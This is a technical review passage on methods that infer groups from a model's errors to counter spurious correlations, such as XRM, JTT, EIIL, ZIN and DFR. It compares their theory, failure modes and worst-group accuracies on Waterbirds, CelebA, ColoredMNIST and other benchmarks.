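With two classes, the probability of flipping a label that differs from the prediction is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the model's confidence in that prediction. A prediction at 50% confidence never flips the label, one at 75% flips it half the time, and one at 95% flips it 90% of the time. The image twins start with output weights of zero, so every class has the same probability and no labels flip at first.

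The draw happens again at every update, so confidence mainly determines how soon a label flips. Moderate confidence is enough to flip a label if it persists. At 55% confidence, a label has a 10% chance of flipping at each update and about a 90% chance of flipping at least once over 22 updates.

If the second twin has begun to associate water with waterbirds, it may confidently predict "waterbird" for a landbird on water in the first twin's half, and the label changes to match. The first twin then learns from this image that water means "waterbird", whereas the original label would have been evidence against that rule. As a result, the first twin makes more confident background-based mistakes on the second twin's half and flips labels there. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber".

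If the process flipped the labels of all 240 minority images and no others, the background would match the label in every training image. A twin that used only the background would then fit its data perfectly, with no exceptions left to memorise, which is why XRM needs no early stopping. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that almost all the flips were in the two minority groups and that the number of flips levelled off as training progressed.

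### Choosing and using the twins

XRM still has settings to choose, such as the learning rate and weight decay. Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten combinations and kept the one with the most labels that differed from the originals at the end of training. They reasoned that each flipped label indicates a confident held-out mistake, which suggests reliance on a misleading cue. They discarded the rare runs in which the twins misclassified every example of a class.

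This criterion needs no group labels, but it could select twins that are confidently wrong for other reasons. It worked well on Waterbirds, where the share of flipped labels was closely related to the second model's worst-group accuracy. In a search over learning rates and weight decays, the combination with the most flips led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%. Quite different settings came close to the best result, so they needed less precise tuning than a stopping time does.

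To divide the data, XRM uses the cross-mistake rule:

$$e(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if either twin misclassifies } x\\ 0 & \text{if both twins are right}\end{cases}$$

Every training example has one twin that did not train on it, so the rule always includes a held-out prediction. Neither twin trains on the validation images, so the same rule can divide those too. Combining the two environments with the class labels gives the groups for group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO with these groups reached 87% in the stopping-time comparison, the same as with the true groups.

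The rule has to use the original labels because the twins learn to agree with the flipped ones. The short program in the paper overwrites the training labels before applying the rule to them, so anyone adapting it should save a copy of the originals first.

XRM always produces two environments, even when people would define more. In a test on pictures in three styles (art, cartoons and sketches), its environments matched the styles fairly well for houses and not at all for dogs. Pezeshki and colleagues then trained a method that aligns features across environments and tested it on styles left out of training. Its lowest accuracy on any style was 77.3% with XRM's environments, 77.7% with human-defined ones and 71.6% with random ones. Inferred environments can evidently be useful without matching the categories people would choose.

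### Why held-out errors help

A network misclassifies a training image when the rule it has learned gives the wrong answer and it has not memorised that image as an exception. Early stopping is meant to reveal the rule's errors before memorisation hides them. Testing the network on images it has not trained on avoids this problem, because it can't have memorised their labels.

The fully trained network from Sagawa and colleagues misclassified 40% of the waterbirds on land in the test set, but none of the 56 in the training set. If it had not trained on those 56, it would probably have misclassified about 22 of them.

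But 22 out of 56 is still a poor recall, so XRM also flips labels. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that twins trained in the ordinary way would classify roughly half of the minority examples correctly, which would spread those examples over both environments. Flipping labels keeps a network from learning more of the core feature, and holding out data reveals what it has failed to learn. They tested XRM without each component and report that both are essential, but give no accuracies for these tests.

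The twins seem to become heavily biased. In one experiment, each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress. The task was to identify the clothing, and the digit matched it in 99% of the training pictures. An ERM model's outputs depended mostly on the digit but partly on the clothing. When the researchers removed the digit, the XRM model's outputs barely varied between pictures, so it almost ignored the clothing. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% with XRM's groups and 85.3% with the true groups, compared with 50.7% for ERM.

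The twins' limited capacity may also contribute to XRM's stability. In the main image experiments, including those on Waterbirds, the twins were single linear layers on top of a frozen, pretrained network. They could reweight existing features but not learn new ones, which makes memorising individual images harder. These results don't show how well XRM would work if the twins could adjust every layer.

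A mistake on held-out data can come from a wrong label as well as from a spurious cue. Pezeshki and colleagues note that an earlier method, CrossSplit, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data but treats confident held-out mistakes as signs of wrong labels. XRM relies on spurious cues causing more of these mistakes than wrong labels do.

Pezeshki and colleagues also applied XRM to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with no environment labels, this time training a full network. When the twins classified held-out images of planes and deer correctly, the planes were typically in blue skies and the deer on green landscapes. The misclassified images looked less typical, which suggests that the twins had relied on background colour. The evidence is a random selection of pictures from each side of the split, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes the background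 explains. However, finding the pattern didn't require anyone to suspect background colour beforehand.

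## When the errors mark the wrong examples

Methods that split data by early errors treat the feature a network learns first as the one to remove. This works on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately made the background misleading. In other datasets, the feature learned first may be the reliable one. Splitting by errors can then train the second model to ignore the core feature and rely on the spurious one.

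### What pooled data cannot show

Lin and colleagues prove that pooled training data cannot reveal which feature is spurious unless someone adds an assumption or further information. Their example is the two-colour ColoredMNIST. In its pooled training data, shape and colour match the label in these proportions:

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
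| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different datasets produce exactly these numbers. In ColoredMNIST, shape determines the label, apart from random errors, and colour's reliability differs between the environments. In MCOLOR, colour determines the label, apart from random errors in 15% of cases, and shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The core feature is shape in ColoredMNIST and colour in MCOLOR, but pooling the environments in equal parts makes the two datasets impossible to distinguish with any statistical test.

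The same swap works in general. If $x_v$ is the core feature and $x_s$ the spurious one, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(x_v,x_s,y)=P(x_s)\,P(y\mid x_s)\,P(x_v\mid y,x_s)$$

The right-hand side describes a process that draws the spurious feature $x_s$ first, then the label from it, and then the core feature from both. In this process $x_s$ determines the label, yet the data have the same distribution as before.

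Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both datasets and tested them on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy on ColoredMNIST | Test accuracy on MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

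IRM does well on both ColoredMNIST and MCOLOR because the environment labels show which feature's reliability varies. For the other methods, the two datasets have the same training distribution, so they should learn the same rule from both. Suppose a network follows shape on a share *s* of the images where shape and colour disagree. Its test accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.65*s* on ColoredMNIST and 0.85 − 0.75*s* on MCOLOR, so a method that does better on one dataset must do worse on the other. EIIL's 67.2% on ColoredMNIST implies that *s* is 0.88, which predicts 19% on MCOLOR, close to the actual 17.8%.

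### Four versions of the digit dataset

Pezeshki and colleagues ran a similar test on XRM, their method of training two networks to copy each other's confident mistakes. They added a second pair of datasets, in which shape is the more reliable feature during training. Within each pair, the pooled training data are again indistinguishable. The XRM column gives the accuracy of group DRO when it uses XRM's environments.

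| Dataset | Core feature | Shape right in training | Colour right in training | ERM | XRM | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| InverseCMNIST | Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| InverseMCOLOR | Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM does better than ERM when shape is the core feature and worse when colour is. This holds whichever feature is more reliable in training, so XRM's performance seems to depend more on how quickly a network learns a feature than on how well the feature predicts the label.

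The scores probably understate how much accuracy is lost by choosing wrongly. By the formulas above, a network that scores 71% on ColoredMNIST should score about 15% on MCOLOR, but the reported score is 57%. The ERM scores are also inconsistent, since 37% on ColoredMNIST implies about 54% on MCOLOR, and the reported score is 85%. The runs within each pair must have differed in something other than the training distribution, perhaps because the researchers chose settings separately for each dataset.

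### When the reference model learns the core feature

A method can also fail when the easy cue is the misleading one, if the reference model has come to rely on the core feature instead. Creager and colleagues studied this on ColoredMNIST by varying the share of wrong labels while keeping colour's average reliability at 85%.

When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, ERM learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on the supplied environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded colour rule, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the failure came from the reference model, not from the second round of training.

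If 5% of the labels are wrong and the reference model uses only shape, it misclassifies exactly the images with wrong labels. In the resulting split, shape is right for every image in one environment and for none in the other. Colour is right 85% of the time in both, because it is assigned based on the final label, including any errors. Invariant learning on this split would discard shape and keep colour, which is right only 10% of the time at test.

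Creager and colleagues found the same dependence in their small regression task. They built reference models by hand, with a setting α that controlled which inputs the model used, from only the core inputs (α = 0) to only the spurious ones (α = 1). EIIL recovered the right weights only when α was high.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that the result depends on which feature is more reliable in the pooled data. They made artificial data in which the spurious feature's reliability changed halfway through a time period, while the core feature's reliability stayed fixed. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test sets, in which the spurious feature matched the label between 10% and 99.9% of the time.

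| Core feature's reliability | Spurious feature's reliability (first half, second half) | Average of the two halves | ERM | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9%, 70% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 99.9%, 80% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 99.9%, 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 99.9%, 70% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% |
| 80% | 99.9%, 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 99.9%, 90% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% |

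EIIL's lowest accuracy was below ERM's only in the first row, where the core feature was clearly the more reliable of the two. In the second row, where the two features were about equally reliable, EIIL's lowest accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's, but its mean accuracy over the four test sets was 18 points lower.

XRM may be less vulnerable to this problem. On InverseCMNIST, shape was ten points more reliable than colour, and XRM still led to 82% accuracy. EIIL failed on ColoredMNIST when shape was more than about five points more reliable than colour. The comparison is loose because the two methods' second stages of training also differed.

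### Using information from outside the images

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, divides the data according to additional information, such as the time or place of each observation, rather than a reference model's errors. It requires that no division based on this information changes the core feature's relation to the label, and that for every spurious feature, at least one division changes its relation to the label.

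A search that can assign each example freely, as EIIL's can, violates the first condition. It could separate the images where shape matches the label from those where it doesn't, which would make shape look unstable. Only the reference model's reliance on the spurious feature steers the search away from such a split.

In the first row of the table above, ZIN used the time of each example and reached 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments. On real data, EIIL's results varied widely. In a task that predicts house prices, its mean squared error on newer houses was 0.96, twice ERM's 0.48, while ZIN reached 0.33 by using the year of construction. In a task that identifies land cover from satellite data, EIIL raised accuracy on African locations, which were not in the training data, from 58.3% to 64.8%. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude but only 62.5% with climate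 variables. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict land cover, so it violates the first condition. Someone therefore still has to judge which outside information is suitable.

### Mislabelled examples

A wrong label can turn an ordinary image into an error. Suppose the reference model for Waterbirds uses only the background, and some of the labels are wrong at random. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" then enters the error set. A landbird on water with the same wrong label leaves it, because its label now matches its background. The expected error sets are:

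| Wrong labels in training data | Correctly labelled minority images in error set | Mislabelled majority images in error set | Mislabelled share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 235 | 91 | 28% |
| 5% | 228 | 228 | 50% |
| 10% | 216 | 456 | 68% |

The early model's errors include as many mislabelled images as correctly labelled images with misleading backgrounds when labels are wrong as often as backgrounds are misleading. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, JTT's weight of 100 would raise the share of wrong labels to about 64% of the enlarged training set. A smaller weight would limit this increase, but it would not separate the mislabelled images from the useful ones.

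Label noise that affects only the minority groups instead removes minority images from the error set. If 30% of the 240 minority images had wrong labels, 72 would leave the error set because their labels would match their backgrounds. The remaining errors would all be genuine, but those 72 images would become extra evidence for the background rule. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, identify this noise as an overlooked cause of failure.

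*Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* proposed removing outliers before JTT gives the errors extra weight. But a waterbird in a bamboo forest is also unusual, so an outlier detector could remove some of the images that JTT needs.

Another remedy is to correct the labels first. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) does this by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours. Jo and colleagues report that this works well when errors are equally likely in every group and the network's original training data were clean. The benefit shrinks if those data were noisy too, and shrinks further if the noise is concentrated in minority groups. A likely reason is that many neighbours of a mislabelled minority image then have the same wrong label. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive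 uncertainty* (2022) instead uses the model's uncertainty to choose which examples to repeat. According to Jo and colleagues, this takes two full rounds of training and tends to do worse on clean data.

The method that Jo and colleagues propose avoids training errors altogether. It compares the training images with a small set of validation images that have correct class and group labels, giving more weight to the minority groups in that set. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one collection of points onto another. Each training image *i* gets a score $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The training weights are then

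$$w_i\propto w_i^0\,e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where $w_i^0$ is a starting weight and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The method matches images only within a class, so a landbird with the label "waterbird" has to match real waterbirds. It is likely to lie far from them and get a low weight.

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a clean, group-labelled set. The researchers flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the data that the method reweights, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. The method gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. Clean group labels can therefore solve much of the noise problem, but the main reason for using a model's errors was to avoid needing group labels.

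### Several shortcuts at once

An error set can expose one shortcut but not another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with the UrbanCars dataset. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each independently match the car's class 95% of the time.

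If the reference model used only the background, its error set would be the 5% of images with an unusual background. The second object would still match the class in 95% of those images. Giving the errors 19 times the usual weight would make the background useless as a cue but leave the object 95% reliable.

The results largely fit this calculation. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls below the average when a cue does not match the class. The average is weighted by the training proportions.

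| Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, reference model trained for 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, reference model trained for 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for 1 epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for 2 epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

One extra epoch determined which shortcut the second model relied on more. Li and colleagues trace this to the order in which ERM learned the cues. After one epoch, ERM's predictions on validation images without either correlation matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second epoch, both figures were between 71% and 72%. Stopping early therefore means targeting one shortcut for removal, and the stopping time that works best for it may be wrong for the other.

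The methods still helped overall. On images where both cues were unusual, accuracy was 28.4% for ERM and between 42.5% and 55.8% for the four other models in the table.

True labels for only one cue cause the same problem. With background labels alone, group DRO dropped 26.9 points on unusual objects, compared with 11.3 for ERM. With labels for both cues, its drop was 3.6 points. Li and colleagues got the best combined result, a drop of 5.9 points on images where both cues were unusual, by training separate final layers on images with altered backgrounds or objects. That method doesn't need labels for individual images, but someone has to know every type of shortcut in advance.

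Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Networks learned to associate watermarks with cartons because many training pictures of cartons contain a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a watermark to every test image lowered accuracy by 25.4 points for ERM and 33.5 points for EIIL, which also depended slightly more on backgrounds than ERM did. JTT's results were close to ERM's throughout.

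Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, reach a more favourable conclusion about methods that don't use group labels. They made pictures with an ordinary photograph at the top and a coloured digit or item of clothing at the bottom. The colour and type of the lower image were both misleading cues, but they supplied labels only for the type. Retraining the final layer on data balanced by this known cue did much worse than balancing by both cues, particularly when colour was strongly correlated with the class. Their own method, which retrained the final layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class, did better than balancing by the known cue, and its advantage grew as the correlation with colour strengthened.

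The two studies may disagree because they used different reference models. Li and colleagues used errors from networks trained for one or two epochs, when a single cue could dominate. Ghaznavi and colleagues used losses from a fully trained network, and those losses may reflect all the shortcuts the network uses. They also report that, in several cases, a random final layer on top of the trained network can provide useful splits for choosing settings. The network's features therefore seem to contain information about the groups, even if training wasn't stopped at the right time.

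### Groups that are harder without a shortcut

Some groups have more errors simply because their examples are difficult. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, built a two-class task with two equally large groups and no link between group and label. The easy group contained flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group contained medium-sized mammals and carnivores. Flowers and medium-sized mammals formed one class, while aquatic mammals and carnivores formed the other.

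The network learned the easy group much faster. The gap in test accuracy between the groups peaked after a few steps and then narrowed, but it remained large even after the network fitted every training image. An early error set would therefore consist mostly of examples from the hard group. For example, if a reference model misclassified 5% of the easy group and 30% of the hard group, the hard group would make up 86% of the errors, even though the data contain no misleading cue to remove.

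Training on both groups together can also widen the gap. Bell and Sagun compare the accuracy gap *d* after joint training with the gap $\tilde d$ between networks trained on each group separately:

$$k=\frac{d}{\tilde d}$$

A *k* above 1 means that joint training makes the disparity worse. Across 30 such tasks, *k* was 1.19 for a ResNet-18, a fairly small modern image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. For the ResNet-18, *k* was highest early in training, when methods such as JTT collect their errors.

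Bell and Sagun found a similar pattern when they trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, using equal numbers of images from each racial category and the same age distribution in each. Accuracy was lowest on images that annotators had labelled as Black, and most of the gaps between categories were larger than when a separate network was trained on each category. Making the images labelled as Black twice as likely to appear in training narrowed the gaps, and adding new images from that category narrowed them further.

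Upweighting errors could therefore help a hard group even though the usual explanation of why it works would be wrong. An invariance penalty is harder to justify in this case because there is no cue for the second model to ignore.

If a dataset has group labels, the pattern of errors can help distinguish a shortcut from general difficulty. A shortcut helps one class and hurts another. For JTT's reference model on Waterbirds, for example, a land background raised the error rate for waterbirds but lowered it for landbirds. A background that merely made images harder to classify should raise the error rate for both.

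A reference model may also fail to separate the groups at all. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how much the minority group's share of a class differed between EIIL's two environments. The difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on datasets with spurious correlations, but only 0.8 for the rarer class of CivilComments and 1.1 and 1.9 for two classes of MultiNLI. They argue that the group attributes in these two datasets do not predict the label and so barely affect the network's final layers. Training length may also matter, since JTT's briefly trained reference model did separate the MultiNLI groups to some extent.

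### When betting against the easy feature makes sense

Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and recommend XRM only for problems where the user wants a network to ignore the feature it learns fastest, because such features are often shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues similarly say they aim to reduce a trained model's reliance on its shortcuts, not to identify spurious features from the data alone. Both positions assume, without a guarantee, that the features a model learns most easily are suspect.

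Lin and colleagues' results on ColoredMNIST and MCOLOR suggest that EIIL has higher expected accuracy than ERM only if the probability that shape is the core feature is above about 54%. This probability can't be determined from the training data, so it has to come from knowledge of the task.

The assumption is reasonable when people know what the labels mean and the easy feature is not part of that meaning. A bird's species does not depend on the scenery behind it, and pneumonia does not depend on which hospital collection an X-ray came from. Accurate labels make the assumption safer. If the core feature fully determines the label, a reference model that has learned it perfectly makes no errors, so the error group is empty and the split does no harm. Any errors must then come from a misleading cue or from examples the model has not yet learned to recognise.

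Splitting data by an early model's errors is likely to fail when the easy feature defines the class, as colour does for the state of a traffic light. It is also risky when the labels record uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Even the best possible model would make many errors on such data, and treating those errors as signs of a shortcut could make the second model give less weight to its most reliable predictor.

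## Validation labels, simpler methods and current results

JTT trains both of its models without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used a group-labelled validation set to choose the reference model's training time, the weight λ, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. They chose the settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on that set. The validation labels identify which cue the method should work against, and most of JTT's gain disappears without them.

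### Choosing settings without group labels

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice, once for worst-group validation accuracy and once for average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
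|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. It then does worse than an ERM model tuned with group labels, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

Choosing settings by average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, which let both models memorise minority images. JTT also lowers average accuracy by several points when it works, so choosing by the average can favour settings under which JTT has little effect.

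The labelled set can be small, though. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, about the same as with the full set. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 images) was enough to reach 82.2%.

The drop on Waterbirds makes sense because the small validation sets probably contain few waterbirds on land. If waterbirds are as common in the validation set as in training, 119 images include about 14 waterbirds on land, and 60 images include about seven. With only seven, one image changes the measured accuracy for that group by 14 points. At the training rate, the smallest CelebA set would include only eight or nine blond men, so its good result may be partly luck.

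Waterbirds also has an unusually helpful validation set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced its backgrounds within each class, so half of its images have a misleading background, compared with 5% of the training images. A random sample of 119 training images would contain only one or two waterbirds on land.

### Retraining the last layer with the same labels

Pezeshki and colleagues object that earlier methods for inferring groups still need group-labelled examples, which could be used to correct the model directly. They argue that a small labelled set is enough to retrain a network's last layer and get excellent worst-group accuracy.

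Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, does this. It freezes an ERM network except for the final layer, then retrains that layer on held-out data containing equal numbers from every group. Ghaznavi and colleagues list these worst-group accuracies, most of them from earlier papers:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | UrbanCars |
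|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL with group DRO | 77.2% | 81.7% | 61.2% | 67.0% | 76.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 79.5% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 79.6% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 73.1% |

DFR does better than JTT on all five datasets, by six to seven points on Waterbirds and CelebA. It also needs less compute, because it trains the full network only once. So someone who has the whole labelled validation set and knows the cue has little reason to use JTT on these datasets.

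*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) describes a similar method developed at the same time. The method trains a network with ERM on one part of the data, then retrains only the final layer with group DRO on a separate part that has group labels. In one Waterbirds experiment, the labelled part was 30% of the training data.

The separation matters because the network has memorised many of the minority images it trained on. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the network's features, minority images stood apart from the majority more clearly if the network had not trained on them. Limiting group DRO to one layer also makes overfitting less likely. When group DRO trained the whole network, worst-group validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs, while training accuracy stayed close to 100%.

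Last-layer retraining looks weaker when the labels cover only some of the cues. UrbanCars has two cues, the background and a second object, and Ghaznavi and colleagues treat one as unlabelled. On that dataset, DFR scored 79.6% and SELF scored 83.2%. SELF still depends on an early model, because it fine-tunes the last layer on the examples where the finished network and a copy saved earlier in training disagree most. It also reached 91.6% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, using group labels only to choose settings. An early model can therefore help choose examples even if nobody trains a second full network.

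### Methods that use no group labels

To work without any group labels, a method has to replace them both in training and in choosing settings. XRM chooses its twin networks by the number of flipped labels, then uses their mistakes to divide the validation data. Pezeshki and colleagues compared XRM with other methods and recorded where each one used group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

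| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% | 63.9% |
| EIIL | None | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% | – | – |
| JTT | None | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 58.9% |
| BAM | None | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
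| ERM | Validation | 66.4% | 55.1% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 66.9% |
| EIIL | Validation | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 73.4% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 76.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Without any group labels, JTT beats ERM only on Waterbirds, and EIIL does worse than ERM on all three datasets where it has a result. XRM comes within 0.1 points of group DRO with true groups. Pezeshki and colleagues call JTT the second-best method without group labels, but their table lists another method, BAM, at 79.8%. XRM leads JTT by more than 20 points but leads BAM, its closest competitor, by 0.6.

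Over a wider set of seven datasets, group DRO averaged 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human ones. The whole advantage comes from the two-colour ColoredMNIST, where the supplied environments are of little use to group DRO and the scores were 69.7% with XRM's groups and 10.1% with human ones. On the other six datasets, the human groups gave a slightly higher average, at 80.1% against 79.5%.

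The method that Ghaznavi and colleagues propose, Environment-based Validation and Loss-based Sampling (EVaLS), uses the error split only to choose settings:

1. Train a network with ERM, and divide the validation data at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, take the *k* examples with the highest loss and the *k* with the lowest loss in each class, and retrain the final layer on them.
3. Divide the second half with EIIL's search, then by class, and choose *k* by the lowest accuracy in any of the resulting subsets.

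High-loss examples come mostly from the minority and low-loss examples mostly from the majority, so the selected set can be roughly balanced. Ghaznavi and colleagues analyse when this is possible, assuming that the network's outputs follow a bell curve in each group. If the minority's outputs vary more than the majority's, some pair of cut-offs always balances the groups. If they vary less, the minority's share ε of the class must satisfy

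$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \text{sigmoid}\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}}-\mu_{\text{min}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2-\sigma_{\text{min}}^2)}-\log\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\text{min}}}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's outputs. With standard deviations of 2 for the majority and 1 for the minority, and means 4 apart, the minority must make up at least 3.4% of the class. If the means are only 3 apart, it must make up at least 10%. A weak cue, or one that the network has largely stopped using, therefore makes a small minority impossible to balance in this way.

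EVaLS reached 88.4% on Waterbirds, 85.3% on CelebA and 82.1% on UrbanCars. Using true group labels to choose *k* gave 89.4%, 84.6% and 83.5%, so the labels made little difference. They matter far more for JTT, probably because EVaLS retrains only one layer, which leaves far fewer settings that can go wrong. CelebA is a better test than Waterbirds, where EVaLS has an extra advantage because half of the validation images used for retraining already have a misleading background. Ghaznavi and colleagues did not apply the label-free version to MultiNLI or CivilComments, where EIIL's search barely separated the groups.

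### How much comes from balancing the classes

The rarer class is usually overrepresented in an error set, so giving the errors extra weight also balances the classes. Balancing classes requires no group information. To test the effect of class labels alone, Pezeshki and colleagues ran group DRO with class labels instead of group labels. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO with class labels only | Group DRO with XRM's groups | Group DRO with true groups |
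|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 67.3% | 88.1% | 86.5% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 68.4% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 67.2% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 80.3% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.4% | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

Class labels account for about 60% of XRM's gain on MetaShift and 40% on CelebA, but almost none on Waterbirds. On ImageNetBG, which tests networks on photographs with changed backgrounds, no choice of groups improved on ERM.

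Group labels hardly matter for training on CivilComments. When Pezeshki and colleagues used them only to choose an ERM model's settings, the model reached 74.0%, as good as group DRO with true groups. This fits earlier findings that balancing the class labels alone was comparable to group DRO, and that EIIL improved on ERM even with a constant reference model. CivilComments is therefore a poor test of whether a method has found the groups. MultiNLI is only a somewhat better test, since choosing settings with group labels raised ERM from 67.9% to 72.0%, about three quarters of group DRO's gain.

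Results on Waterbirds conflict. Fazla and Hashemi measured 81.2% for ERM with balanced classes, while Pezeshki and colleagues measured 66.8% when they reweighted the classes equally. The papers evidently differ in some other training choice that affects the result more than the balancing does. By the first figure, class balancing alone beats EIIL's published results and comes within about five points of JTT's. Balancing the true groups in Fazla and Hashemi's setup gave 90.0%, so using background information still added about nine points.

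The high figure also affects how to interpret Kumar's blur test. The test sampled its four inferred groups equally, which balanced the classes too. The ERM baseline didn't balance the classes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the minority images.

### Clusters, distances and memorisation

Several methods keep the first model but replace its errors with another signal. SPARE, for example, clusters an early network's outputs within each class.

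Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, cluster internal features instead of outputs. They train a network briefly and compute, for each image and several layers, the matrix

$$G=\frac{1}{M}\,\phi^{\top}\phi$$

where φ holds the activity of each feature at *M* positions in the image. Each entry measures how strongly two features occur together, wherever they appear. The matrix therefore describes colour and texture but discards the layout, which suits backgrounds such as forest or water. The method, GramClust, groups images with similar matrices, combines the clusters with the class labels and passes the result to group DRO. It divides the validation set with the same clusters, so it needs no group labels to choose settings. A cue that consists of an object's shape or position would be harder to find this way.

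*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the average feature vector of each class and flags the examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. The paper describes this method in terms of distances, but it is a form of error split, because the flagged examples are exactly the errors of a classifier that assigns every example to the nearest average.

The theory also matches. Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1, the cue is +*B* or −*B*, and they agree with probability ρ. Li and colleagues prove that the distances separate the minority from the majority if

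$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1$$

This is the same threshold as for a network in its first training steps. Using a fully trained network's features therefore makes early stopping unnecessary, but the method still needs a strong cue.

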